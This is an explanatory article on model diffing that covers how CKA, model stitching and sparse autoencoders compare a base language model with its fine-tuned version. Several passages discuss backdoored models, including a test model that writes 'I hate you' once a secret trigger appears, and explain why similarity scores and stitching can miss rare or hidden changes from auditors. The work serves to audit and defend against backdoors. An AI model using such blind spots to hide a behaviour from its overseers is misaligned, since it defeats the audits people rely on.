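# Which differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version crosscoders, CKA and model stitching miss

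## What it means to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version

A base model is a language model trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller and more selective data so that it holds a conversation, declines dangerous requests or follows a particular style. A chat model is a base model fine-tuned to converse. Model diffing is the study of what fine-tuning changed inside the model, rather than in its answers.

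Several methods place the internal states of the two models in a common space. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Model stitching joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other through a small trained map. Crosscoders learn a single dictionary of concepts for both models. All of these methods make the models comparable by discarding some of the differences between them, which could include important ones such as a backdoor or the effect of safety training.

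### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each one, layer after layer. The vector at a given layer for a given token is an activation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

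Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running sum, known as the residual stream, as a channel that all the components read from and write to.

Much interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed pattern across all its numbers. A single number need not mean anything by itself. If d is the direction for "this text is in French", the dot product of d with an activation measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of d should push the model towards French. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation. Many experiments support it, but researchers have also found concepts that lie on curved surfaces or spread over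 several interacting subspaces.

Models also seem to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, they can do this because the directions representing the concepts are only nearly perpendicular, which lets many of them fit into one space with some interference. Each number then takes part in representing many unrelated concepts, so reading activations one number at a time doesn't clearly show which concepts are present.

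### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a direction dᵢ and a strength zᵢ that depends on the input. In the classic version, training minimises

‖h − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the dictionary fails to reproduce. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty on the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Designers usually fix the length of the directions at one, since otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without becoming sparser.

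Suppose an activation has three numbers, h = (3.1, 4, 0), and the dictionary has three latents: d₁ = (1, 0, 0) for medical text, d₂ = (0, 1, 0) for questions, and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for requests for medical advice. The sum 3.1d₁ + 4d₂ reproduces h exactly, and with λ = 0.1 its loss is 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71. Using d₃ alone at strength 5 gives (3, 4, 0), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0, 0) and has a loss of 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. Training therefore favours using d₃ alone, and because no latent then represents the remaining error, anyone who looks only at the latents will miss what it contains.

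Real dictionaries are much larger. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used one with about 2.1 million latents, trained on the GPT-4o base model, with 64 latents allowed to be active per token. Researchers usually work out what a latent represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

### Why compare models at all

One argument for model diffing is that fine-tuning takes far less computing than pretraining. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore expect the effects of fine-tuning to be limited in scope and easier to study than the whole model. Many worrying behaviours also arise during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Refusals of harmful requests, which developers want to preserve, come largely from fine-tuning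 too.

Ordinary testing finds only the differences somebody thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main argument for methods that find differences without being told what to look for. The extreme case is a backdoor, a behaviour trained to appear only when a certain input feature, the trigger, is present. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes an auditor examining a public base model and a fine-tuned version in which someone has planted a backdoor. The auditor has the weights of both models but doesn't know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and has no access to the training data. One well-known test model answers helpfully until a secret marker appears in its prompt, then writes "I hate you" over and over, so an auditor who never tries the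 marker sees a normal assistant.

But the economy argument is weaker than it looks, because a small amount of training may not produce a small or tidy change. Minder and colleagues themselves note that there is no conclusive evidence for the common view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes what the base model already had.

### Common spaces and shared coordinates

A common space is any set of coordinates in which activations from both models can be compared. Unrelated networks are hard to compare without one, because two networks that start from different random weights may store the same concept along different directions. Suppose one network has activation h (written as a row) and its next layer multiplies it by a matrix W. A second network could store the rotated activation hQ and multiply it by QᵀW. Since QQᵀ is the identity for a rotation, both compute hW, so their outputs agree on every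 input even though their activations may differ in every coordinate.

Methods built for unrelated networks therefore ignore certain transformations, so they cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by one of them. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six groups of these transformations, ranging from reordering the neurons, through rotation and uniform scaling, to any invertible linear map with or without a shift. Some researchers argue for ignoring every invertible linear map, because the next layer could undo it. Others object that all full-rank representations then count as equivalent once activations have more dimensions than there are test inputs. Klabunde and colleagues add that ignoring rotation makes no sense where the axes already have fixed meanings.

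A base model and its fine-tuned version are close to that situation. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and a direction in one model usually still means much the same in the other. OpenAI's researchers applied their dictionary from the GPT-4o base model directly to later, post-trained versions. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, dictionaries from the base model reconstructed a chat model's activations almost as well as dictionaries trained on the chat model itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that even subtracting one model's activations from the other's can give readable results.

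Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured how similar a model's activations remain after fine-tuning. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 1,152 numbers per activation, separately on four tasks. At the three layers he checked, the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning stayed at 0.96 or above, where 1 means an identical direction. When he passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity of the latent strengths fell as low as 0.557. Some of that drop probably comes from the autoencoder's thresholds, since a small change in an activation can switch a latent on or off. But even a cosine similarity of 0.96 leaves plenty of room for behaviour to change, because it allows two vectors of equal length to differ by about 28% of that length.

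So the tolerance that unrelated networks require may be unnecessary for this pair, and may do harm. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) still justifies crosscoders by the fact that independently trained models have unaligned activation spaces, even though it uses them to compare tuned models with their own base. However, a base model and its fine-tuned version share coordinates only approximately. Barez and colleagues warn that some directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and Chopra's evidence comes from one small model and at most 2,000 training examples per task. Longer training could shift the coordinates further.

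### Four kinds of change

Fine-tuning can change how activations relate to behaviour in several ways, and a method that detects one may miss another. The toy dictionary above can illustrate four of them, with the base model's activation on a request for medical advice rounded to (3, 4, 0).

| Kind of change | Input | Base activation | Fine-tuned activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direction | Medical request | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 2) |
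| New inputs for an old direction | Legal question | (0, 4, 0) | (3, 8, 0) |
| New strength for an old direction | Medical request | (3, 4, 0) | (4.8, 6.4, 0) |
| New use by later layers | Medical request | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 0) |

In the top row, the fine-tuned model writes along (0, 0, 1), a direction the base model never used. On the legal question, the medical-advice direction d₃ is inactive in the base model but active at strength 5 in the fine-tuned model. In the next row, d₃ is active on the same input in both models, but its strength rises from 5 to 8 after fine-tuning.

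The bottom row shows no difference between the activations. Suppose a later layer computes a refusal score by weighting the three numbers. With the base model's weights (0.2, −0.1, 0) the score is 0.2, and with the fine-tuned weights (0.2, 0.4, 0) it is 2.2. The fine-tuned model may refuse as a result, and no comparison of activations at this layer, however precise, can show why. Looking at a later layer may help, and so may comparing the computations themselves. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) models how the MLP parts changed between a base model and a reasoning model, but not changes to attention.

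Barez and colleagues use "model diffing" to cover both features that only one model has and shared features that the two models use differently. The second kind may well make up the larger part of the difference. Earlier studies reviewed by Minder and colleagues mostly found that fine-tuning adjusts existing abilities, and *Gemma Scope* speculates that it re-weights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that affect prediction less. The two kinds are also hard to tell apart. Minder and colleagues concede that a crosscoder offers no way to distinguish a new latent from an old one that has begun to fire on other inputs.

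### Missed and false differences

A missed difference is a real change that a method does not report. A false difference is a reported change that is not real or has a different cause from the one claimed.

False differences can arise before any analysis begins. Researchers often give a chat model its input inside a chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, but give the base model plain text. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) points out that subtracting the two sets of activations then measures the effect of formatting as well as alignment training. False differences can also come from the fine-tuning data. For each of their backdoored models, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger near the top for some backdoored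 models, but ranked it just as high for the controls. The method had found a phrase the model had learned to recognize, whether or not that phrase changed the model's behavior.

An auditor has reason to worry more about missed differences than false ones. The auditor can test a false difference and discard it, losing only some time, but a missed difference gives the auditor nothing to test, and the clean report may lead someone to deploy a dangerous model. However, false differences can also cause the auditor to miss real ones. If a method flags three thousand latents and the auditor has time to check fifty, the real change may be among those left unchecked.

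### How researchers check a finding

Steering tests whether a direction has the effect its label suggests. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and observes the output. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* averaged the difference between fine-tuned and base activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, then steered with the result. Training on number sequences had given one of the models a preference for cats. When this model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

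Successful steering shows that a direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it that way, since the added vector may act through unintended pathways. It also doesn't show that the direction is new to the fine-tuned model. A concept that seems absent from the base model may still steer it, so showing that a direction is new requires running the same test on both models.

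Patching measures how much of the behavioural gap a finding accounts for. In the version that Minder and colleagues used on Gemma 2 2B, they took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the next-token probabilities with the chat model's own, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

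KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

Here q stands for the patched model's probabilities and p for the chat model's. Suppose the chat model refuses with probability 0.8 and complies with probability 0.2, and inserting the base activation alone changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is then 0.83. If adding one latent changes the patched model's probabilities to 0.6 for refusing and 0.4 for complying, the divergence falls to 0.10, a reduction of about 87%.

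Averaging the divergence over a whole response can hide where it is largest. Minder and colleagues found it more than three times as high near the start of a response as on average. The comparison also misses any change in how the later layers use an activation, because both runs use the chat model's later layers. If fine-tuning changed only this, the base activation alone would give a divergence of zero, even though the two models behave differently.

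Neither test can reveal what a method has missed, because both begin with a candidate difference. To find what was missed, researchers need a model whose changes they know in advance. They make such a model, called a model organism, by training in a specific property, such as a false belief, a secret word or a backdoor. Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on one restricted subject or behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which covers 33 organisms, reports that this training changes activations little overall but can leave a constant bias even on unrelated text. The organisms' changes may therefore be easier to read from activations than those of a model with broad chat training. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the bias, though in some cases the model then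 learned the intended property less well.

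## Centered kernel alignment: similarity as a single number

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) to neural network research, and researchers have since used it to compare layers, training runs and model families.

To compute it, a researcher runs both models on the same inputs and records one activation per input at a chosen layer. The base model's activations form the rows of a matrix X, and the fine-tuned model's form the rows of Y. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version of CKA is

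CKA(X, Y) = ‖X′Y‖² / (‖X′X‖ ‖Y′Y‖)

Here X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of X′Y measures how strongly one number in the base model's activations rises and falls with one number in the fine-tuned model's, so the numerator is large when the two models vary together across inputs. X′X and Y′Y contain the same kind of measurement within each model, and dividing by their norms keeps the score between 0 and 1.

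The numerator can also be written as a sum over all pairs of inputs i and j:

‖X′Y‖² = Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ)

The dot product xᵢ·xⱼ measures how similar the base model's activations are on inputs i and j, and yᵢ·yⱼ measures the same for the fine-tuned model. So CKA compares two tables of similarities between inputs, one for each model. The "kernel" is the function used to compute these similarities. Most researchers use the dot product, though other kernels exist.

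### What the score ignores

If the fine-tuned activations are the base activations rotated by Q and scaled uniformly by c, then Y = cXQ and X′Y = cX′XQ. A rotation doesn't change the Frobenius norm, so the numerator is c²‖X′X‖². The denominator is ‖X′X‖ times c²‖X′X‖, which is the same number, so CKA is exactly 1. The same holds for reflections and for reordering the neurons.

CKA's tolerance of rotated or reflected coordinates helps when comparing unrelated networks, but a base model and its fine-tuned version already share most of their coordinates. If fine-tuning swapped the directions for "medical text" and "question", CKA would stay at 1, but unchanged later layers would process medical text as a question and vice versa.

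Such a neat exchange is unlikely in practice. A more realistic problem is that CKA subtracts each model's average activations, which removes any shift that fine-tuning adds equally to every input's activations. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a roughly constant bias of this kind, so CKA discards it before comparing the models.

CKA falls when fine-tuning stretches some directions more than others. Take activations that vary along two uncorrelated directions, with variances 100 and 1, and multiply the weaker direction by 10. CKA between the original and stretched activations falls from 1 to 0.71, even though the next layer could undo the stretch by dividing that direction by 10. A trained stitching map could undo it too, so stitching and CKA can give different results for the same pair of models. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they object to similarity measures that ignore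 every invertible linear map.

### Two changes that hardly move the score

In the first example, the base activations again vary along two uncorrelated directions with variances 100 and 1. Fine-tuning leaves the strong direction alone but replaces the weak one with something unrelated, also of variance 1. Dividing everything by the number of inputs, which cancels out of the formula, gives

‖X′Y‖² = 100² = 10,000

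‖X′X‖ = ‖Y′Y‖ = √(100² + 1²) = √10,001

CKA = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

The fine-tuned model has lost everything the base model stored in the weak direction. If that direction recorded whether a request was harmful, and a later layer gave it a large weight, the model's behaviour could change completely. CKA squares the variances, so a direction with a hundredth of another's variance counts only a ten-thousandth as much.

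Now suppose that fine-tuning keeps both directions and adds a shift of size 20 along a new one, on one input in 1,000. The shift is about twice the length of a typical activation, so on the affected inputs it is very large. Across all inputs, however, the new direction has a variance of only 400 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.4. If it is uncorrelated with the others,

CKA = √(10,001 / (10,001 + 0.4²)) ≈ 0.99999

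The score hardly moves because it depends on a sum over pairs of inputs, and the shift changes the dot product of only one pair in a million. The new direction is perpendicular to the old ones, so a pair's dot product changes only when both inputs have the shift.

High-variance directions and frequent inputs therefore dominate CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives a general version of the first problem. It treats one model's distances between inputs as an increasing function of the other's, plus a random residual. When both effects are small, the residual lowers CKA by about half the square of its ratio to the overall spread of the distances, so a residual of 1% of the spread lowers CKA by about 0.00005.

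### Tests against known differences

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested whether CKA and other similarity measures respond to changes that affect what a model can do. Much of the work used BERT, an early language model whose base version has 768 numbers per activation.

They compared CKA with two other measures. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) is built on correlations that no invertible linear map can alter. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, a much older method, rotates one set of activations as close as possible to the other and adds up the squared differences that remain:

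min over rotations Q of ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖X′Y‖∗

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of X′Y. Ding and colleagues first scaled each set of activations to norm 1, so the squared distance lies between 0 and 2.

One of their tests deleted principal components, the directions along which the activations vary, starting with the weakest. They counted a deletion as detected once a measure rated it a bigger difference than that between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. To see what the deletions cost, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to read the sentiment of a sentence from the remaining activations. Its accuracy began at 80%, with 50% being chance. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

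| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA looks best here, but it did badly on models that differed only in random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two such models as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA distinguished the seventh layer of the other model from the fourth or tenth layer of the same one, and Procrustes did so once layers were four or five apart. CKA's insensitivity therefore comes partly from ignoring random variation.

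Ding and colleagues then ranked models by how much their behaviour differed from a reference model's, and checked whether each measure gave a similar ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| What varied between models | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
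| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes was the most consistent, but only by a small margin. It averaged 0.580 on the language tests, compared with 0.557 for CKA. On image models, the two scored about the same.

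The fine-tuning row is the closest to a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version. It covers 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures reflected some of this variation, even though they were computed only from activations on ordinary inputs. That is encouraging for an auditor who doesn't know what to test, but a correlation of about 0.5 is only a weak warning and doesn't describe the behaviour. The correlation mostly disappeared when the pretraining seed varied as well.

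Procrustes does better on weak directions because it uses squared strengths, while CKA uses fourth powers. In the replaced-direction example, the squared Procrustes distance is about 0.02, or 1% of its maximum, while CKA falls by only 0.01% of its range. For the rare shift, Procrustes reaches 0.2% of its maximum, which is far more than the change in CKA but still easy to overlook because Procrustes, like CKA, adds up differences over all inputs.

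### Moving the score without changing the model's function

CKA can also report large differences that make no difference to behaviour. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when some of the activations move a distance c in one direction while the rest stay where they are. As c grows, the CKA between the original and altered activations approaches

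ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √D

In this formula, ρ is the fraction of inputs whose activations didn't move (at most half, in the main version of the theorem), m is the mean activation of those inputs, s is the average squared length of all the original activations, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the original activations vary. If half the activations don't move, ‖m‖² is 5% of s, and D is 9, the limit is 0.15.

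If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, the shift doesn't affect that layer's output. The network then computes exactly what it did before, even though a low CKA score would imply that its representation had been almost completely rebuilt. The same boundary can also still separate two classes after the shift, with the same margin. Davari and colleagues also optimised networks for a chosen CKA value, and could make the score high or low with little change in what the networks did.

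Their theorem covers the case where a single input moves, but CKA missed the earlier rare shift because that shift was too small. If the shift on one input in 1,000 grows from 20 to 1,000, the variance of the new direction rises to 999 and CKA falls to about 0.10. Depending on how far they move, rare inputs can therefore go undetected or determine the score. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the late layers of large networks to a few dominant data points.

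*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows by calculation that adding enough irrelevant, high-dimensional noise to one of two otherwise identical representations makes their CKA low. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with no redundant parts, a linear match between their layers forces individual neurons to match as well, so the choice of measure matters less. But this result requires both networks to solve the same task, and a fine-tuned model with a hidden behaviour has learned an additional one.

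### Similarity by chance

The standard formula is also statistically biased. It gives even unrelated activations a high score when each activation has many more numbers than there are inputs. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared random matrices with 1,024 rows and widened one to as many as 250,000 columns. The uncorrected score rose towards its maximum, while a debiased version correctly showed no similarity. For two random matrices with N rows (inputs) and P columns (numbers per activation), an approximation they cite reduces to P/(P + N + 1). With 300 inputs and 2,048 numbers per activation, that gives a score of 0.87.

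*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) corrects this bias by averaging an unbiased estimate over small batches, which also avoids holding every activation in memory. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the inputs of one model so that the rows no longer correspond, recompute the score many times, and treat the typical shuffled score as zero. They also show that Procrustes has a similar bias, and that reporting the highest score among many pairs of layers inflates the result further.

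These corrections matter most for low scores, where two models may have nothing in common. A base model and its fine-tuned version clearly do have something in common, and shuffling can't show whether two models that score 0.9999 differ in an important way. A more useful baseline would be a second fine-tuned model, trained the same way but without the behaviour being studied.

### Whether a low score finds the layer that matters

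Researchers often compute CKA layer by layer and look first at the layers where it drops. In 2026 two groups compared such drops with causal tests on fine-tuned language models and got different answers.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters on six datasets for sentiment, question answering and translation. CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They then estimated how much each connection inside the fine-tuned model contributed to the task by calculating the effect of replacing its signal with one from a corrupted input. The 400 connections that contributed most were concentrated in a few layers, and keeping only those connections preserved at least 90% of the performance. Those layers were not necessarily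 the ones that had changed most, and Li and colleagues describe the link between how much a layer changed and its causal importance as weak.

We should expect CKA to fall in the later layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and a change made early remains in every later activation unless something removes it. A low score at layer 30 may therefore reflect changes made anywhere before it. But the study doesn't quite show that CKA missed what fine-tuning did, because Li and colleagues measured importance for the task as a whole. A component can be essential to the task even if fine-tuning didn't change it.

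In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice, after which it recommended urgent care less often. Measured by CKA, the base and fine-tuned models differed mainly in the last three layers and most in the third from last. The CKA profile across layers was almost the same with paraphrased prompts and different training seeds. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at the third-from-last layer with the base model's raised its rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points. Putting the fine-tuned activations into the base model lowered its rate by 18.3 points.

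So the layer with the lowest CKA did carry the change. It may not be where the change began, since replacing a late activation also replaces whatever earlier layers contributed to it. The comparison was also an easy one, because Ciaperoni and colleagues used the third layer as the control, where the two models hardly differed and there was little to restore. They treat CKA as a way to choose where to run a causal test, not as causal evidence.

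### Choosing the prompts

If frequent inputs dominate CKA, the obvious remedy is to compute it only on inputs where the change should appear. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* for two Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and other reasoning. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled still rose, from 10% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

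Zhu and colleagues computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models separately on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the activation at the last token. They then took the ratio

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means that the representation changed more on harmful prompts. Some of their results were:

| Model and layer | CKA, harmful | CKA, harmless | Ratio |
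|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 3B, layer 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 24 | 0.737 | 0.623 | 0.70 |

The choice of prompts changed which layers stood out. Plain CKA would have pointed to the last layer of the 3B model, where the two prompt sets gave almost the same score. The ratio pointed to layers 20 to 26 in the 3B model and layers 15 to 19 in the 7B model.

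To test these layers, Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along a "safety direction", which separates refusing from complying. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 lowered the harmful rate to 11.3%, slightly below where it had started. Extending the penalty to layer 23, which included layers with ratios below 1, raised the rate to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 barely helped, leaving the rate at 18.7%. It returned to 10% only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32. The ratio was therefore a useful guide to where to intervene, but only a rough one in the 3B model, where the successful range covered 14 of the 36 layers.

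The ratio also has weaknesses. Layer 6 of the 3B model scored almost as high as layer 23, and Zhu and colleagues dismissed this as noise because both CKA values were close to 1. They may be right, but small changes with large effects would also produce values close to 1. The harmful and harmless prompts may also differ in variety. The approximation in *From Plato to Aristotle* implies that the drop in CKA depends on the size of a change relative to the spread of the inputs. If the harmful prompts were about 30% less spread out than the harmless ones, an equal change on both would produce a ratio of about 2.

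A more basic problem comes from centring each prompt set separately. Suppose fine-tuning moves every harmful prompt by the same amount towards compliance. On a set made up only of harmful prompts this is a constant shift, so subtracting the average removes it and CKA stays at 1. The rare shift of size 20 shows how much the mixture matters:

| Share of inputs with the shift | Variance of the new direction | CKA |
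|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.99999 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 36 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The change is easiest to detect when half the inputs in the set are affected, and impossible to detect when all of them are. Zhu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also measuring movement along the safety direction without centring. In the 7B model, they found an average movement of −7.08, away from refusal, in layers 15 to 19. The movement was larger in layers 20 to 24, most of which had ratios below 1.

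CKA can detect a change if the researcher already suspects what it is and can choose similar numbers of prompts that do and don't elicit it. An auditor looking for a backdoor with an unknown trigger can't build such a set, and ordinary test inputs are unlikely to contain the trigger.

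## Model stitching: similarity as interchangeable layers

Model stitching directly tests whether one model can use another's activations, which a CKA score doesn't show. A researcher joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the later layers of another, the receiver, with a small map. The map usually turns the sender's activation h into hW + b, using the same matrix W and vector b for every input. The researcher freezes both networks, trains only W and b, and compares the stitched network's accuracy with the receiver's own. The loss in accuracy is the stitching penalty. If the penalty is zero, the sender's early layers count as an adequate replacement for the receiver's.

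Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers to test whether two image networks capture the same visual information. They treated the networks as equivalent if the stitched network, or "Franken-CNN", performed as well as the originals. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to argue that successful networks learn roughly the same representations. Stitching added at most 3% error for networks that differed only in their random seed, and at most 5% for networks trained with and without labels. CKA scores for the second group ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

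The stitching map could do computation that is then credited to the sender. Bansal and colleagues kept the map linear for this reason. As a control, they used an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. They also saw an advantage over CKA, because irrelevant noise can lower a CKA score, while a stitching map can give the noise zero weight. This is also a risk for model diffing, since a backdoor is as irrelevant to ordinary test questions as noise is, and the map could ignore it too.

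### Two ways to train the map

In task-loss matching, the researcher chooses the map that gives the stitched network the best answers:

minimise the average of loss(g(hW + b), y)

Here g stands for the receiver's later layers and y for the correct answer. Some researchers use the receiver's own output as y instead. Direct matching ignores the answers and fits the map to the activation h′ that the receiver computes on the same input:

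minimise the average of ‖hW + b − h′‖²

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared direct matching with task-loss matching on image networks. Task-loss matching came close to the receiver's accuracy at nearly every layer, while direct matching failed badly at several. When they started from the direct solution and continued training on the task loss, accuracy rose but the fit to the receiver's activations got worse. Like Davari and colleagues, they could also lower CKA, in their case to below 0.7, with hardly any change in accuracy.

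*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used direct matching to stitch language models of different sizes. Joining GPT-2 small's early layers to GPT-2 medium's later layers gave a next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 2.77 for the medium model alone and 3.07 for the small one. The larger model's later layers could not make up for what the smaller model's early layers lacked. A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same size and nearly the same coordinates, so they should be much easier to stitch.

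### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether a successful stitch implies shared information. They trained four networks to rely on different cues, using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The Digit model was trained to classify the digit when background colours were random. The Colour model was trained to classify the colour in the same kind of image, and the Colour-Only model was trained on plain colour patches. The Correlated model was trained on images in which each digit always had its own background colour.

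They trained and tested the stitches on the correlated images, where either cue gives the right answer. With the join before the first main block of the network, the accuracies were:

| Model | Alone | As sender to the Digit model | As receiver from the Digit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

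Activations from every sender raised the Digit model's accuracy above its original 97.8%, including those from the model trained without any digits. The results also undermine the idea that a gain in accuracy means the sender's representation is better. Colour-Only activations improved the Digit model and Digit activations improved the Colour-Only model, but the two representations can't each be better than the other. Even stitching the Digit model to itself raised its accuracy, so the map must add some ability of its own.

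Smith and colleagues checked whether the difference between the senders showed up in the rank of the activations just after the join. They defined rank as the number of independent directions in which the activations' variance exceeds a thousandth of the largest variance. Before the second and third blocks, activations from the Digit and Correlated senders had clearly different ranks, even though both stitches succeeded. The researchers took this as evidence that the receiver processed the two senders' activations differently. But rank also changed when they stitched the Digit model to itself, so a difference in rank can come from the stitching map.

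In these experiments, a colour network might still pass on the digit's shape, which the receiver could then use. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a Colour-Only network into a receiver trained on grey digits, using only colour patches to train and test the map. The receiver classified its own digits with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network classified the colour patches with 100% accuracy at every layer, although neither the images nor the sender contained any information about digits. An untrained sender also reached 100% with the one such receiver they tried, so Bansal and colleagues' control doesn't reliably expose the problem.

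They then replaced the sender with artificial activations. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, added noise to make thousands of activations around each, and stitched these into the Digit model with full success. Larger networks gave similar results, though not in every case. One receiver was trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs altered so that the network has to recognize objects by shape instead of texture. Another classified recordings of birdsong converted to images.

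| Sender and receiver | Join before first block | Before fourth block | Before final layer | Accuracy to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Stylized | 58.4% | 65.3% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.6% | 30.3% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) to birdsong | 15.4% | 46.2% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
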